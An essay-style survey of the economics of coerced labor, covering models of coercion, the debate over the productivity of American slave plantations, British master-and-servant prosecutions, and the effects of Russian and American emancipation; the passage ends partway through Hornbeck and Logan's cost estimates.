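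The worker's outside option, *ū*, is what life would be worth to them if they got away. Before work begins, the employer chooses an amount of coercion, *g*. In the model *g* is called "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor employers. A worker who refuses the employer's terms ends up with *ū* − *g* instead of *ū*, so they will accept terms that are worse by *g* than they would accept without coercion.

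If *c*(*a*) is the worker's cost of effort and *c*′(*a*) is the rate at which it rises, the wage for success is

**w = (1 − a) c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g**

Each unit of coercion therefore cuts this wage by one unit. In the table's invented example, a successful harvest sells for 210, the outside option is worth 10, effort costs the worker −100 ln(1 − *a*), and coercion costs the employer *g*²/200. The worker's payoff includes fatigue and pain as well as wages.

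| | Chance of success | Coercion (g) | Expected output | Employer's profit | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coercion | 36% | 0 | 75 | 20 | 10 |
| Coercion | 46% | 46 | 96 | 28 | −36 |
| Coercion, harvest sells for 250 | 54% | 54 | 135 | 48 | −44 |
| Coercion, outside option worth 30 | 41% | 41 | 85 | 20 | −11 |

Coercion and effort rise together because the employer pays the wage only after success. Cutting the wage by one unit saves the employer 0.36 on average when the worker succeeds 36% of the time, and 0.46 when the worker succeeds 46% of the time. An employer who wants more effort therefore has more to gain from coercion, and coercion makes the employer want more effort because it lowers the wage paid for success.

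A higher price increases coercion in the same way, by making success more valuable, so a trade boom could worsen conditions. Anything that makes an employer more productive has the same effect. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, the reverse of what models of free labor markets usually predict. They also find that trade in slaves made enslaved people worse off, because it moved them to more productive owners, who used more force.

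In the model, an employer uses less force when workers have better outside options, although one might expect it to use more to stop them from leaving. The employer has to give such workers more, which makes their effort more expensive. It therefore settles for less effort, pays the success wage less often, and gains less from using force to cut that wage. In the example, raising the outside option by 20 improves the worker's payoff by 25, because coercion also falls by about 5.

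Pay is a poor guide to how workers fare in this model. The coerced worker in the second row earns about 57 on average, slightly more than the 55 for the worker in the first row, because success is more frequent. But the coerced worker also works harder and faces a much heavier punishment after failure. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this point against Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who argued that American slavery may have been economically efficient and found that enslaved people's incomes were close to those of comparable free workers.

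Coercion raises output in this model but is socially inefficient. In the example, output rises by 21, but the sum of the two payoffs falls from 30 to −8. The worker loses 46 whether or not the harvest succeeds. The employer saves 46 in wages only when it succeeds, an average saving of about 21, and spends about half of that on coercion. The worker therefore loses more than the employer gains, and the employer uses coercion because the worker bears most of the waste. When coercion is cheap enough, it also pushes effort so high that the extra output is worth less than the added effort.

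### Which assumption makes coercion efficient

*Why Were Workers Whipped?* (Chwe, 1990) uses a similar model, in which threatening pain can be a rational way to make someone work. The people who suffer the pain are poor in the sense that they have bad alternatives. This would explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adult ones.

In Chwe's model, coercion typically makes the arrangement more efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that this result differs from theirs because the employer in Chwe's model cannot change the worker's outside option. Workers can turn down the job and be no worse off, so they accept only terms that are at least as good as leaving. The threat of punishment works somewhat like a fine for someone who has no money. It can produce effort that the employer could not otherwise have afforded to reward, and the employer must raise pay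 to compensate for the expected pain.

If the employer can make leaving worse, the worker loses this protection. The employer can then take from the worker without offering anything in return, and the result is a loss of efficiency rather than a gain. This assumption is closer to slavery, since slaveholders used guards, pursuit and the law to make escape dangerous. Chwe's assumption suits a job that people can really refuse, however harsh it is.

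One employer's coercion can also make other employers' workers worse off. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker who escapes may end up with another coercive employer. If the chance of that is 50%, an average coercion level of 40 across the economy lowers every worker's outside option by 40. Workers then have less reason to leave, and by the reasoning above, every employer uses more force. An earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), adds that employers can also end up worse off than if none of them had used coercion. A likely reason is that the extra output lowers the price they all receive.

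The model can also explain why labor shortages have sometimes increased coercion and sometimes reduced it. When workers are scarce, output becomes more expensive, which encourages coercion, but workers also get better alternatives, which discourages it. Coercion rises if the effect on prices is larger. Serfdom declined in Western Europe after the Black Death, while forced labor increased in Eastern Europe as its population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the East differed because Western demand kept the prices of its grain and other farm products high, and because its serfs had fewer and weaker cities to escape to.

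All these results depend on the employer having trouble getting workers to work hard. If an employer could dictate how hard someone worked, the amount of coercion would no longer depend on prices or outside options.

### When owners tighten control

Acemoglu and Wolitzky have their own explanation for why coercion was rare in care-intensive work. Forced workers will tend to neglect the knowledge that a complicated job on one estate or in one workshop requires, because learning a skill that is useful only to their present employer leaves them worse off. The skill makes their effort more valuable to that employer, who then uses more coercion. For the same reason, they might even gain by sabotaging the employer's equipment. A skill that is useful elsewhere improves their outside option and reduces coercion, so they have an unusually strong reason to learn it.

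This explanation and Fenoaltea's psychological one have different implications for careful work that needs little training, such as packing fragile goods. Under Fenoaltea's, anxiety and resentment would cause breakages there too. Under this one, the worker has hardly any skill to avoid learning. Evidence from such jobs could help distinguish the two explanations. The Roman record probably cannot, because the two agree about skilled craftsmen.

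Competition can increase or reduce coercion in these models. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use less coercion when rival producers sell more and the price falls. Coercion rises when competition moves land and workers to the most productive employers. Competition among employers for workers might protect workers best, but the model excludes it. Law and custom tied serfs to the land, and slaveholders acquired people by force or purchase, so neither landlords nor slaveholders had to attract workers.

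Unless the law or the workers' alternatives change, a profit-seeking owner in these models has reason to loosen control mainly where monitoring is poor and careless work is expensive. The owner of a trading business might promise a manager freedom after years of honest accounts. On a cotton plantation, a foreman could see everyone's pace from the end of the row, so a higher cotton price gave the owner a reason to drive people harder.

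## How productive were American slave farms?

Economists have studied the output of coerced labor most closely on the cotton plantations of the American South. Census takers there recorded crops, land, livestock and enslaved people in 1860, so researchers can compare individual slave farms with free ones. They have argued about the comparison for decades, partly because calling slavery "efficient" can mean at least four things:

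1. Slave farms produced more per worker than free farms, or more from the same labor, land and equipment.
2. Owning slaves paid as well as other investments.
3. Slavery left people better off in total, counting the enslaved.
4. Slave farms could survive in competition with free ones.

Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, an owner could get rich by keeping most of what enslaved people produced, even if they produced no more than free workers.

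### Returns to slaveholders

In 1905 the historian Ulrich Phillips, an apologist for slavery, argued that it had become a burden to planters in its last decades. His only quantitative evidence was that slave prices had risen steeply. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested the argument in 1958 by treating the purchase of a person as an investment (Sutch, 2018, *The Economics of African American Slavery*). They estimated how much cotton a field hand would produce over an expected lifetime, subtracted the cost of upkeep and supervision, and calculated the yearly return on the purchase price.

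The return on enslaved men was typically 4.5 to 6.5%, and over 10% on the best land along the Mississippi, while other investments paid 6 to 8% or less. The return on enslaved women was 7 to 8%, because owners also profited from their children, whom Phillips had left out. Owners could put the children to work or sell them, and many sold them. By Sutch's figures, an enslaved teenager in Virginia in 1850 had an 11 to 14% chance of being sold to a trader within ten years.

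Conrad and Meyer assumed that a plantation spent $7 to $10 a year on bought food and clothing for each hand. That figure looked too low to anyone who accepted the economist Douglass North's view that the South imported much of its food, because buying all provisions could cost $25 to $40. Robert Gallman later checked a sample of 5,229 farms that he and William Parker had drawn from the 1860 census, and found that the large plantations grew more than enough to feed themselves. The economist Edward Saraydar put the return on field hands at no more than 1.5%, but later researchers rejected his calculation. Sutch's best guess for the South as a whole is 6 to 8%.

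### Why low productivity would not have ended slavery

A return of 7% does not show that slave farms were productive. Conrad and Meyer themselves pointed out that a working market in slaves more or less guarantees a normal return, because the price of a slave adjusts to what buyers expect to earn.

Suppose an owner keeps $70 a year from an enslaved person's work after paying for upkeep and supervision, and other investments pay 7%. If we ignore the person's age and any children, buyers will pay about $1,000 for that person. If more productive free farms then push down the price of cotton until the owner keeps only $35 a year, the person's price falls to about $500, and a new buyer earns 7% again. Existing owners lose half of what they held in that person, but this gives them no reason to free anyone, because they would then lose the other half too.

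This is why Sutch says that slavery could always compete with free labor through adjustments in the price of slaves. Land prices could fall as well. Jenny Bourne of Carleton College puts the market value of the nearly 4 million people enslaved just before the Civil War at $3.1 to $3.6 billion. That value could have fallen a long way before owning people became unprofitable, which would have happened when a person's output no longer covered the cost of food, shelter and enforcement. An employer of free workers has less room to absorb a loss, because workers can leave if their pay falls.

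Competition among slaveholders could also work against milder treatment. If an enslaved person's price was $1,000, an owner who let people work less and kept only $50 a year from each person's work would earn 5%, while the neighbors earned 7%. Sutch argues that owners had to drive people as hard as other plantations did to stay in business, and that those who refused left the business to harsher owners. In this example, though, the milder owner would not go bankrupt. Someone who had inherited the plantation without debts could accept 5% indefinitely, but could always make more money by selling people to a harsher owner.

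The share of enslaved people held in groups of 50 to 200 rose from about 19% in 1850 to 22% in 1860. This suggests that large plantations were more profitable than smaller ones, but the extra profit could have come from better organization or from making people work harder.

### The productivity index

Fogel and Engerman (1974), in *Time on the Cross*, compared farms by total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labor, capital and land:

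**G = Q / (L^0.58 × K^0.17 × T^0.25)**

Q is the value of output, L is labor, K is capital such as tools and machinery, and T is land. The exponents are estimates of each input's share of the value of output. A farm that uses 10% more labor than another, with the same land and capital, has to produce about 6% more to get the same score.

Their first calculation showed Southern agriculture to be 6% more productive than Northern agriculture. They then reduced the figure for Southern output because Southern livestock weighed less, and the figure for Southern labor to allow for domestic servants and the larger share of women and children among field workers. Finally, they measured land by market value instead of acreage, which cut the South's land from 126% of the North's to 51%. After these changes the South was 41% more productive, and a more detailed calculation from the Parker-Gallman sample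 lowered this to 35%.

The table gives their results by region and farm size, with Northern farms set at 100. The Old South here means the states that sold more slaves to other states than they bought, and the New South means the states that bought more than they sold.

| Enslaved people on the farm | Old South | New South | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 113 | 109 |
| 1–15 | 103 | 127 | 118 |
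| 16–50 | 125 | 176 | 158 |
| 51 or more | 135 | 155 | 146 |
| All slave farms | 119 | 153 | 140 |

Slave farms scored about 28% higher on productivity than free farms in the South and 40% higher than farms in the North. The lead was modest on small slave farms and much larger on those with 16 or more people.

Fogel and Engerman attributed this jump to the gang system, in which drivers pushed groups of workers through the fields at a steady pace. In their description, a hoe gang chopped out weeds and surplus cotton plants while a plow gang followed behind, so that each gang put pressure on the other. Small farms had too few workers for this system.

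Their own statistics only partly supported this explanation. They estimated that the effect of size on productivity accounted for 15 of the 45 percentage points by which plantations with 16 to 50 slaves, the highest-scoring group, outscored free Southern farms. Something else had to explain the other 30 points.

That remainder could be almost anything, because the index counts whatever the inputs don't explain as efficiency. According to The New York Review of Books, Evsey Domar, the economist who formulated this version of the index, worried so much that it would be misinterpreted that he called it the "Residual".

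### Cotton prices, land prices and the weather

The economists Paul David and Peter Temin objected to how the index measured output. Northern farms grew no cotton, so Fogel and Engerman could not compare the two regions' crops by weight. Instead, they added up the value of each region's crops at national prices. This measures revenue, which can be high because a farm's crop is in demand, even if nobody on the farm works especially hard or well.

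The economic historian Gavin Wright stressed how fast demand for cotton was growing. Slave plantations put more of their land and labor into cotton than free farms did, so they gained more from the boom. When Wright compared farms with the same mix of crops, slave farms had no productivity advantage, and large plantations had none over small ones. Fogel continued to argue that size mattered and pointed to the jump at 16 slaves.

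One could fairly defend the planters as businessmen by saying that choosing the most valuable crop is part of running a farm well. But this would not show that coercion made people produce more, unless free farmers were for some reason unable to plant as much cotton.

The treatment of land matters even more for the comparison with the North. Measuring land by market value instead of acreage raises the South's score in the formula by about a quarter, and without that change its 35% lead would be roughly 7%. Acreage is a poor measure because it counts an acre of woods the same as a plowed field. But David, Temin and Wright pointed out that Northern land was expensive partly because it was near railroads, so market value overstated how much land Northern farms used. Fogel and Engerman published a correction in 1977. David and Temin replied that the correction had removed land from the formula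 altogether, and the two sides then disputed who had asked for that.

The census recorded the harvest of 1859, and Wright argued that this was the best possible year for the South. Cotton yields were unusually high, yet the price held up. Fogel and Engerman denied that the year was exceptional and said their main findings would hold even if cotton productivity had been much lower. They attributed 91% of the growth in cotton output during the 1850s to newly cleared land, a switch from other crops to cotton, and the move west, which left 9% for everything else, including good weather.

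*Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) tested this breakdown on 423 cotton-growing counties. If farmers had expanded cotton by giving up corn, cotton should have grown fastest where corn grew slowest. But the two crops tended to grow together, so weather and better farming methods could explain much more of the growth.

*The Effect of the 1859 Crop Year Upon Relative Productivity* attributes more than 20% of the growth in cotton output to the difference between the 1849 and 1859 seasons. Adjusting for this difference removes much of slave farms' measured advantage. The study leaves open whether the adjusted or unadjusted figures are more typical of the period.

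It also found that 1859 was a much better cotton year than 1849 in the New South but a relatively poor one in the Old South. Good weather could therefore explain part of the New South's very high scores. It is a weaker explanation for why slave farms in the Old South still scored about 21% higher than free ones, although high cotton prices could have helped them there too.

Elizabeth Field (1988) re-estimated the comparison with a translog production function, a more flexible formula in which the effect of an extra worker can depend on how much land, capital and labor a farm already has. The index above instead uses the same weights for a family farm and a plantation with a hundred workers. Sutch lists Field's study among eight that tried to settle the matter with various statistical techniques, and calls their conclusions a "bewildering scattering." A better formula cannot recover facts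 that the census takers never recorded, including how long and how hard people worked.

### Uncounted labor

Suppose a slave farm and a free farm have the same land, capital and number of workers, and the slave farm produces 20% more. The index then rates the slave farm as 20% more productive. But suppose its owner also forces each worker to supply 30% more labor than a free worker would, through longer hours or a faster pace. With a labor weight of 0.6, the slave farm's combined input is 1.3^0.6 = 1.17 times the free farm's. Its output per unit of input is therefore 1.20 / 1.17, or about 1.025 times the free farm's, so its real advantage is only about 2.5%.

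Fogel and Engerman counted labor in years, and they acknowledged that if large planters made people work more hours a day or more days a year, the extra work would show up as efficiency. By their formula, slave farms' 28% lead over Southern free farms would disappear if each worker supplied a little over 50% more labor than the index assumed. That is a lot of uncounted work, but less would be needed if the crop mix and the 1859 harvest explained part of the lead.

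Critics found other reasons to think the labor figures were too low. The index measured labor in prime field hands and counted a woman or a child as a fraction of a hand. Wright showed that the fractions for women were much too small. Sutch adds that the sample left out, without explanation, farms with no male slaves or with unusual ratios of women to men. Almost all of these farms were small, so leaving them out probably distorted the comparison between small and large farms.

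An error in the other direction made Northern farms look more efficient than they were. The index counted some of white women's work on Southern farms but none of women's work on Northern farms. Fogel and Engerman calculated that this could have biased the comparison against the South by up to 19%, though probably by much less. It doesn't affect the comparison between slave and free farms within the South.

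Fogel later gave a different answer to the suspicion about long hours. According to Olmstead and Rhode, he maintained in 2003 that people in gangs worked fewer hours than free farmers but worked harder in each hour, and that this explained why gang plantations scored 39% higher than free farms. This may answer the objection about hours, but if the advantage came from greater exertion, owners were still getting more cotton by taking more labor. An index that counted exertion as an input would then show much less of a difference.

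The evidence for gangs is thin. Sutch says that the description of hoe and plow gangs was largely imagined. The passage from Olmsted quoted to support it describes how owners used the whip to make people work. Wright argues that the gang system was going out of use by 1840, two decades before the 1860 census.

*Time on the Cross* originally made the stronger claim that enslaved field hands were better and more diligent workers than free ones, largely because their owners rewarded them. David and Temin pointed out that a productivity index cannot show how good or diligent workers are, and Fogel and Engerman eventually dropped the claim.

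The book had also played down whipping. In a review essay on the controversy, Thomas Weiss describes the book's estimate of 0.7 whippings per worker per year, which came from a single plantation. The historian Herbert Gutman calculated from the same records that someone there was whipped every four and a half days. About 80 whippings a year among a little over a hundred workers would produce both figures. But Gutman's figure is more useful for understanding why people worked, because everyone who saw or heard about a whipping had reason to fear the next one.

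Plantations also put a larger share of their residents to work. *Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's Time on the Cross*, Watkins's summary of the book's results, reports that about two-thirds of the people on plantations were in the labor force, compared with one-third of the free population. Owners found tasks for children and the elderly, and kept nurseries so that mothers could return to the fields. A plantation could therefore produce much more per resident than a free village even if each worker produced the same amount.

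### Better cotton or more violence

The index covers a single harvest. Over the previous sixty years, the amount of cotton an enslaved person picked in a day had risen about fourfold, and historians disagree about why.

Olmstead and Rhode measured the increase from overseers' records of how much each person picked. Their earlier paper, *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, covers 142 plantations and 509 crop years between 1801 and 1862. They attribute the increase mainly to new varieties of cotton. In 1806 the Mississippi planter Walter Burling brought seeds back from Mexico City, and planters in the region spent the next decades crossing them with local cotton and selecting the best plants. The new plants were taller, with larger bolls that grew further from the ground, so a person could pick more in a day. Picking mattered more than any other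 task because it limited how much cotton a plantation could usefully plant.

Baptist (2016), in *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, instead attributes the increase to torture, arguing that owners raised output by making people pick ever faster under threat of the whip.

Regional differences favor the view that new seeds raised picking rates. In 1811, people in the New South picked about 42 pounds a day and people in the Old South about 39. By 1840 the figures were 111 and 61, and by 1861 they were 126 and 83. Breeders developed most of the new varieties in the Mississippi Valley, where the soils and climate suited them best, so picking rates should have risen faster in the west if seeds were the cause. Financial History (2017) reports that economic historians have found many of the claims in Baptist's earlier book unsupported by evidence.

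Western owners may also have used more force, so the gap between regions does not rule out violence as a cause. The timing is a bigger problem for Baptist's explanation, because owners already used the whip in 1801. Violence alone could have quadrupled picking over the next sixty years only if it had become far more effective.

New cotton varieties probably explain most of the increase in how much a person could pick, and force helps explain why owners received nearly all of the benefit. Free farmers whose crop became easier to pick could have finished earlier and taken some of the gain as rest, but enslaved people had to bring in much more cotton instead. Overseers weighed each day's picking and often whipped those who fell short.

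This also complicates the comparison between slave and free farms. The big slave plantations were in the west, which had the best cotton land and the best-adapted seeds, so some of their high productivity would have existed no matter who did the work.

### The cost to the enslaved

A comparison of farm output leaves out the burden of the work on the people who did it. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, try to account for that burden with a model of the whole American economy in 1860. In the model, free workers choose where to live, what job to do and how hard to work, while slaveholders make those choices for enslaved people to maximize profit.

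Allen and colleagues draw some of their evidence from US Army forts, which hired free workers and rented enslaved people from their owners for the same jobs. The forts paid owners 82% of what a free worker earned and also covered the enslaved person's upkeep. Allen and colleagues infer from this that owners kept 82% of the value of the work. *Time on the Cross* had claimed that a typical field hand received about 90% of the income he produced. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 90% covered a whole lifetime, including years when a person consumed more than they produced. Still, they give very different impressions of who benefited.

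In the model, abolishing slavery raises the welfare of the enslaved by about 1,200%, meaning a slaveholder would have had to pay them almost thirteen times as much for them to accept the same life voluntarily. Choosing how much to work is worth as much to them as a 361% raise. Keeping their own earnings is worth a further 81%, and choosing their own job and home another 55%. Slaveholders lose all their profit from slavery, and free workers lose 0.7% because some of the freed people move into their areas and trades.

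These figures are probably too low because they leave out the value of being safe from violence. But the model also assumes that the economy would be efficient without slavery, which almost guarantees that abolition produces a net gain. This assumption does not guarantee that total output rises, because abolition also ends a great deal of forced work. In the model, Southern agriculture shrinks by 29% after abolition, but manufacturing and services grow, and national output rises by 9.1%. Slavery could therefore have increased the output of cotton farms while reducing national output.

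Slavery may also have had one advantage in allocating labor. Allen and colleagues summarize an earlier argument by Naidu that employers of free workers had some monopsony power, meaning they could hold down wages because workers don't leave over every small difference in pay. Such employers hire fewer people to avoid bidding up wages, so some workers end up in less productive jobs. Slaveholders could rent or sell people to the highest bidder, so the market for enslaved labor was closer to perfect competition.

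But free workers often have good reasons to turn down better pay elsewhere, such as staying near their parents or avoiding a place with malaria. Slave traders ignored such preferences, which is partly why the market moved labor so readily to wherever it was most profitable. A sale that appeared in a plantation's accounts as better allocation of labor could separate the person sold from their family.

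### Where economic historians agree

Weiss summarizes a survey of members of the Economic History Association that Robert Whaples published in 1995. Almost all agreed that slavery was profitable and that economic forces alone would not soon have ended it. Most also accepted, some with reservations, that slave agriculture was efficient compared with free agriculture, though 28% of the economists and 35% of the historians disagreed.

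That survey is now three decades old, and the word "efficient" had caused much confusion. A leading textbook of the time said that the measured advantage of slave farms seemed robust, but that many scholars were unsure how to interpret it and that its sources remained a mystery. In 2018, Sutch found still no consensus about technical efficiency and doubted that further work on the same census data would produce one. Scholars therefore agree much more about profits and survival than about output from the same amount of labor.

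Economists have also moved away from the favorable picture of slaves' living conditions in *Time on the Cross*. Fogel later wrote that owners overworked pregnant women so badly that infant deaths rose to extraordinary levels. The productivity index does not account for these deaths.

Economic historians still disagree about whether slavery helped or hindered economic growth. Income per person grew by about 1.45% a year in the South between 1840 and 1860, compared with 1.30% in the North. But Sutch points out that income per person grew more slowly in every part of the South than in the South as a whole, and that much of the overall increase came from people moving, or being moved, to richer land in the west. Sutch also argues that planters put their savings into slaves instead of factories. By contrast, Joseph Francis (2025) argues that slavery promoted American growth by supplying cheap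 farm labor in places where white Americans preferred not to settle.

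## Did markets end coerced labor, and what followed its end?

American slavery was still profitable when the Civil War ended it, so competition from free labor had evidently not led many slaveholders to free the people they enslaved. In several other well-studied cases, growing markets led employers to use more force, though markets might have done more to loosen coercion in other times and places.

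### When demand rose

In the sixteenth century, when serfdom was dying out in most of Western Europe, lords in Poland, Prussia and neighboring lands tied peasants to their estates and demanded more unpaid work from them. Historians call this the "second serfdom". Many of these lords sold rye through Baltic ports to the Netherlands and other Western markets, so each extra day of forced labor gave them more grain to sell.

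Grain exports are a weaker explanation for Russia. Peasants there could move between estates until the government began to restrict this in the late fifteenth century, and a law code of 1649 made it a crime, according to *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017). The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1970 that a shortage of people caused serfdom. Where land is plentiful, free workers can demand high wages, so landowners gain a lot by stopping them from leaving. But when Andrea Matranga and Timur Natkhov compared seventeenth-century Russian districts, they found no link between scarce labor and serfdom. Serfs were much more common along the defense line against nomadic raids, where the state paid cavalrymen with estates and the peasants who lived on them.

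The cotton boom is a clearer case of a market spreading coercion. The first US census, in 1790, counted about 700,000 enslaved people. Soon afterward, the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fiber from the seeds, made the crop profitable across much of the South. The 1860 census counted nearly 4 million enslaved people. Planters and traders had forced hundreds of thousands of enslaved people to move to new cotton land in the Southwest.

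High prices for enslaved people gave owners a reason to keep them alive. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) cites a slaveholder who remarked in 1849 that farmers could once work one person to death and buy another, but that people now cost too much compared with cotton. Hornbeck and Logan point out that the owner of a mule has the same reason not to work it to death.

British industrial employers used a milder kind of coercion. Under the Master and Servant Acts, workers who left before their contract ended committed a crime, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a civil suit. An 1823 act allowed up to three months of hard labor. In 1867 Parliament replaced immediate imprisonment with fines, but workers who couldn't pay or refused to return could still go to jail. Stanziani notes in *The Persistent Servant* that these laws were quite similar to the ones on runaway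 slaves and indentured servants.

In *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2011) found that employers in England and Wales brought over 10,000 of these prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875, more than the number for petty larceny. To see how employers responded to demand for labor, Naidu and Yuchtman used changes in the prices of coal, iron and cotton cloth, which no single employer could control. When the price of iron rose by 25%, districts in iron-producing counties had about 16 more prosecutions a year, compared with an average of 48 per district. The same rise in the price of coal added about 7 in coal counties, and the same rise in the price of cotton cloth added about 10 in the county with the most textile workers. Prosecutions for vagrancy, which the police brought, did not rise with these prices, so it is unlikely that magistrates had simply become stricter.

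Naidu and Yuchtman use a model to explain why good times led to more prosecutions. A worker agrees to a fixed wage, and then the wage at other employers rises or falls. If it rises only slightly above the agreed wage, the worker leaves and the employer doesn't bother to prosecute. If it rises further, prosecution becomes worthwhile, and the threat alone may keep the worker in place. If it rises further still, some workers leave anyway and risk conviction. With the costs and success rates they consider realistic, an employer prosecutes once the gap between the two wages exceeds about 7% of the average wage.

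Workers entered these contracts voluntarily, and some wanted long ones because they offered protection in a slump. When coal owners replaced a yearly contract with a monthly one in 1844, the miners asked for six months. In the model, workers accept a lower wage in exchange for this security, and they can make that bargain only because the law stops them from leaving when wages rise. The Master and Servant Acts were therefore very different from slavery, but they still seem to have held down pay. After Parliament repealed the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose about 1% more in counties where prosecutions per person had been 70% higher.

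### When workers could leave

The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population after 1347, and labor became scarce almost everywhere. In Western Europe, this let peasants bargain for lower dues or move to another lord or a town. In many places, a serf who lived in a town for a year and a day became free. In England, serfdom gradually disappeared over the next two centuries without a law abolishing it. This may be the best example of coercion weakening because workers had alternatives.

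English landowners and employers, however, first responded by restricting workers. Parliament passed the Statute of Laborers in 1351, which Naidu and Yuchtman describe as the first codification of labor coercion in Britain. It capped wages and punished people who left their employers early. The Master and Servant Acts were its distant descendants.

The historian Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that a shortage of labor cannot explain why serfdom declined in the West, because Eastern Europe also lost people but its peasants ended up less free. He thought the outcome depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants. Western villages had a long history of organizing against their lords. In much of the East, lords had led the settlement of new land, and villages were less able to resist them. Brenner also doubted that towns had done much to help peasants become free.

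Economists can reply that the two regions differed in their grain exports and in the strength of their towns, as the theory of labor coercion suggests. But this is compatible with much of Brenner's argument, since peasants could benefit from a better offer only if their lord could not stop them from taking it. In British coal districts, higher wages at neighboring pits led employers to go to court.

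### Who ended it

Enslaved people ended slavery in Haiti through a revolt that began in 1791. The British Parliament passed a law in 1833 abolishing it in most of the empire, after decades of campaigning and a large revolt in Jamaica, and paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation. Slavery in the United States ended through a civil war and a constitutional amendment. Slave prices there had been rising through the 1850s, so buyers can't have expected slavery to end soon.

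The campaign against the Master and Servant Acts came from trade unions, whose members could go to prison for breaking their contracts in a strike. Many working-class men had gained the vote in 1867, and candidates from both parties promised them repeal in the 1874 election. The Conservatives won and repealed the penalties, even though employers, a large part of their base, opposed repeal.

Competition mattered most in Russia, but it was competition between states. No Russian landlord had to free his serfs to compete with a neighbor who sold cheaper grain grown by free workers. Officials had discussed freeing the serfs since around 1800, and Tsar Alexander I considered it in 1820. The government took real steps only after Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, a loss that convinced the government that the country had fallen behind.

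### Russia after 1861

Markevich and Zhuravskaya studied how emancipation affected the Russian economy by comparing 46 provinces in European Russia. Just before the reform, the serf share of the rural population ranged from 0.1% in Arkhangelsk to 83% in Mogilev. Most other peasants lived on state land and paid fixed dues. If serfdom had held back farming, output should have grown faster after 1861 in provinces with many serfs, relative to their own earlier trends.

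Productivity here means the grain harvested per unit of seed, which averaged 3.5 in 1858. In an average province, where 45% of rural people were serfs, abolition raised productivity by 16.5%. At the usual pace of improvement, that increase would have taken 39 years.

Provinces with many serfs might have been about to improve for some other reason, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya used the history of church land. Catherine the Great confiscated most of it in 1764, and the state was less likely to give nobles this land than its other land. Provinces where monasteries had owned many serfs therefore had fewer private serfs a century later, for reasons that had little to do with farming in the 1860s. The 16.5% estimate relies on this difference. They also found no sign that provinces with many serfs were already catching up before 1861.

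A likely reason for the improvement is what economists call the ratchet effect. Landlords could raise a serf's dues almost at will, so a family that brought in a large harvest one year might owe more the next. Emancipation fixed the dues at once, and former serfs could keep whatever they produced beyond them. Some landlords had kept dues stable under serfdom, and productivity did not rise in provinces where this was common. Markevich and Zhuravskaya could not observe these informal arrangements, so they inferred them from how often landlords and peasants agreed on terms after 1861, which is a rough measure.

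The state also required former serfs to buy land from their landlords, mostly with government loans. Village communes received this land, and many periodically redistributed it among households, so a family that improved its plot might lose it. Emancipation by itself raised grain productivity by about 35% in an average province, but the land reform lowered it by about 15%. These two estimates are less certain than the overall effect because they also assume that landlords' debts affected farming only through the timing of the land purchases.

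According to the 2017 draft, industrial output rose by 48% in an average province, and army recruits from former serf families were 1.35 centimeters taller if they were born after emancipation, which suggests that children were eating better. The article appeared in the American Economic Review in 2018. *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary, gives lower figures of 37% for industry and 0.78 centimeters for height.

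Yield per seed doesn't measure how much people worked. A family that weeded more carefully or spent more days in the field would get a better yield, so part of the gain may have come from extra labor. That would still be the opposite of what the defenders of coercion expected, since the former serfs would have worked harder without being forced.

### The South after 1865

Farm output in the American South fell after emancipation. Hornbeck and Logan cite an estimate that it was 33% lower in the former slave states in 1880 than in 1860. This is presumably output per person, because the total cotton harvest had recovered by then.

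Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch argued in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977) that the main cause was that freed people chose to supply almost a third less labor per person than they had under slavery. Fewer women and children worked in the fields, and people worked fewer days and shorter hours. Some of the women's work disappeared only from the statistics, because they were now working unpaid for their own families.

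This reduction in labor can account for much of the fall in output, but probably not all of it. With a labor weight of 0.58, as in Fogel and Engerman's productivity index, a farm that lost a third of its labor and nothing else would produce about 21% less. The loss for the whole region would be smaller, since white farmers had not reduced their work in this way. Wartime destruction and the end of the gang system could explain some of the rest. Gavin Wright pointed out that demand for Southern cotton also grew much more slowly after the war.

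Landowners tried to keep gang labor going by offering contracts that paid roughly two and a half times what free farm work did, but few people accepted. Southern farms now produced less from the same land, equipment and number of workers. Landowners still knew how to run gangs, but they could no longer get people to work in them at a wage that made it worthwhile.

When coerced labor ended, output per worker fell in the South, but farming improved in Russia. The two studies measure different things, but the work also differed. Southern drivers could watch a gang all day and force it to keep up the pace. Russian serfs mostly farmed their own plots out of the landlord's sight, so they could respond to high dues by working less hard. Markevich and Zhuravskaya conclude that monitoring serfs cost owners too much for them to run their estates efficiently. This fits the theory that coercion raises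 output mainly where effort is easy to see.

### Counting the cost to the enslaved

Hornbeck and Logan argue that emancipation made the Southern economy more efficient, even though output fell. They say the usual accounts leave out most of the cost of slave labor, so they compare the value of output with everything it cost to produce, including what enslaved people lost.

Hornbeck and Logan's figures are yearly averages per person in 1860, including children. An enslaved person's labor produced about $60. About $30 went on food, clothing and housing, and the owner kept the other $30. A free person's farm labor produced about $40. They assume that free workers' pay roughly makes up for the burden of the work, since people can turn down work that pays too little.

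They then estimate what slavery cost the enslaved person. Their main estimate starts from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If someone needs a 150% raise to accept an additional 1% risk of death each year, they value their life at about 150 times their yearly income. For a free person who earned $40 a year, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest.

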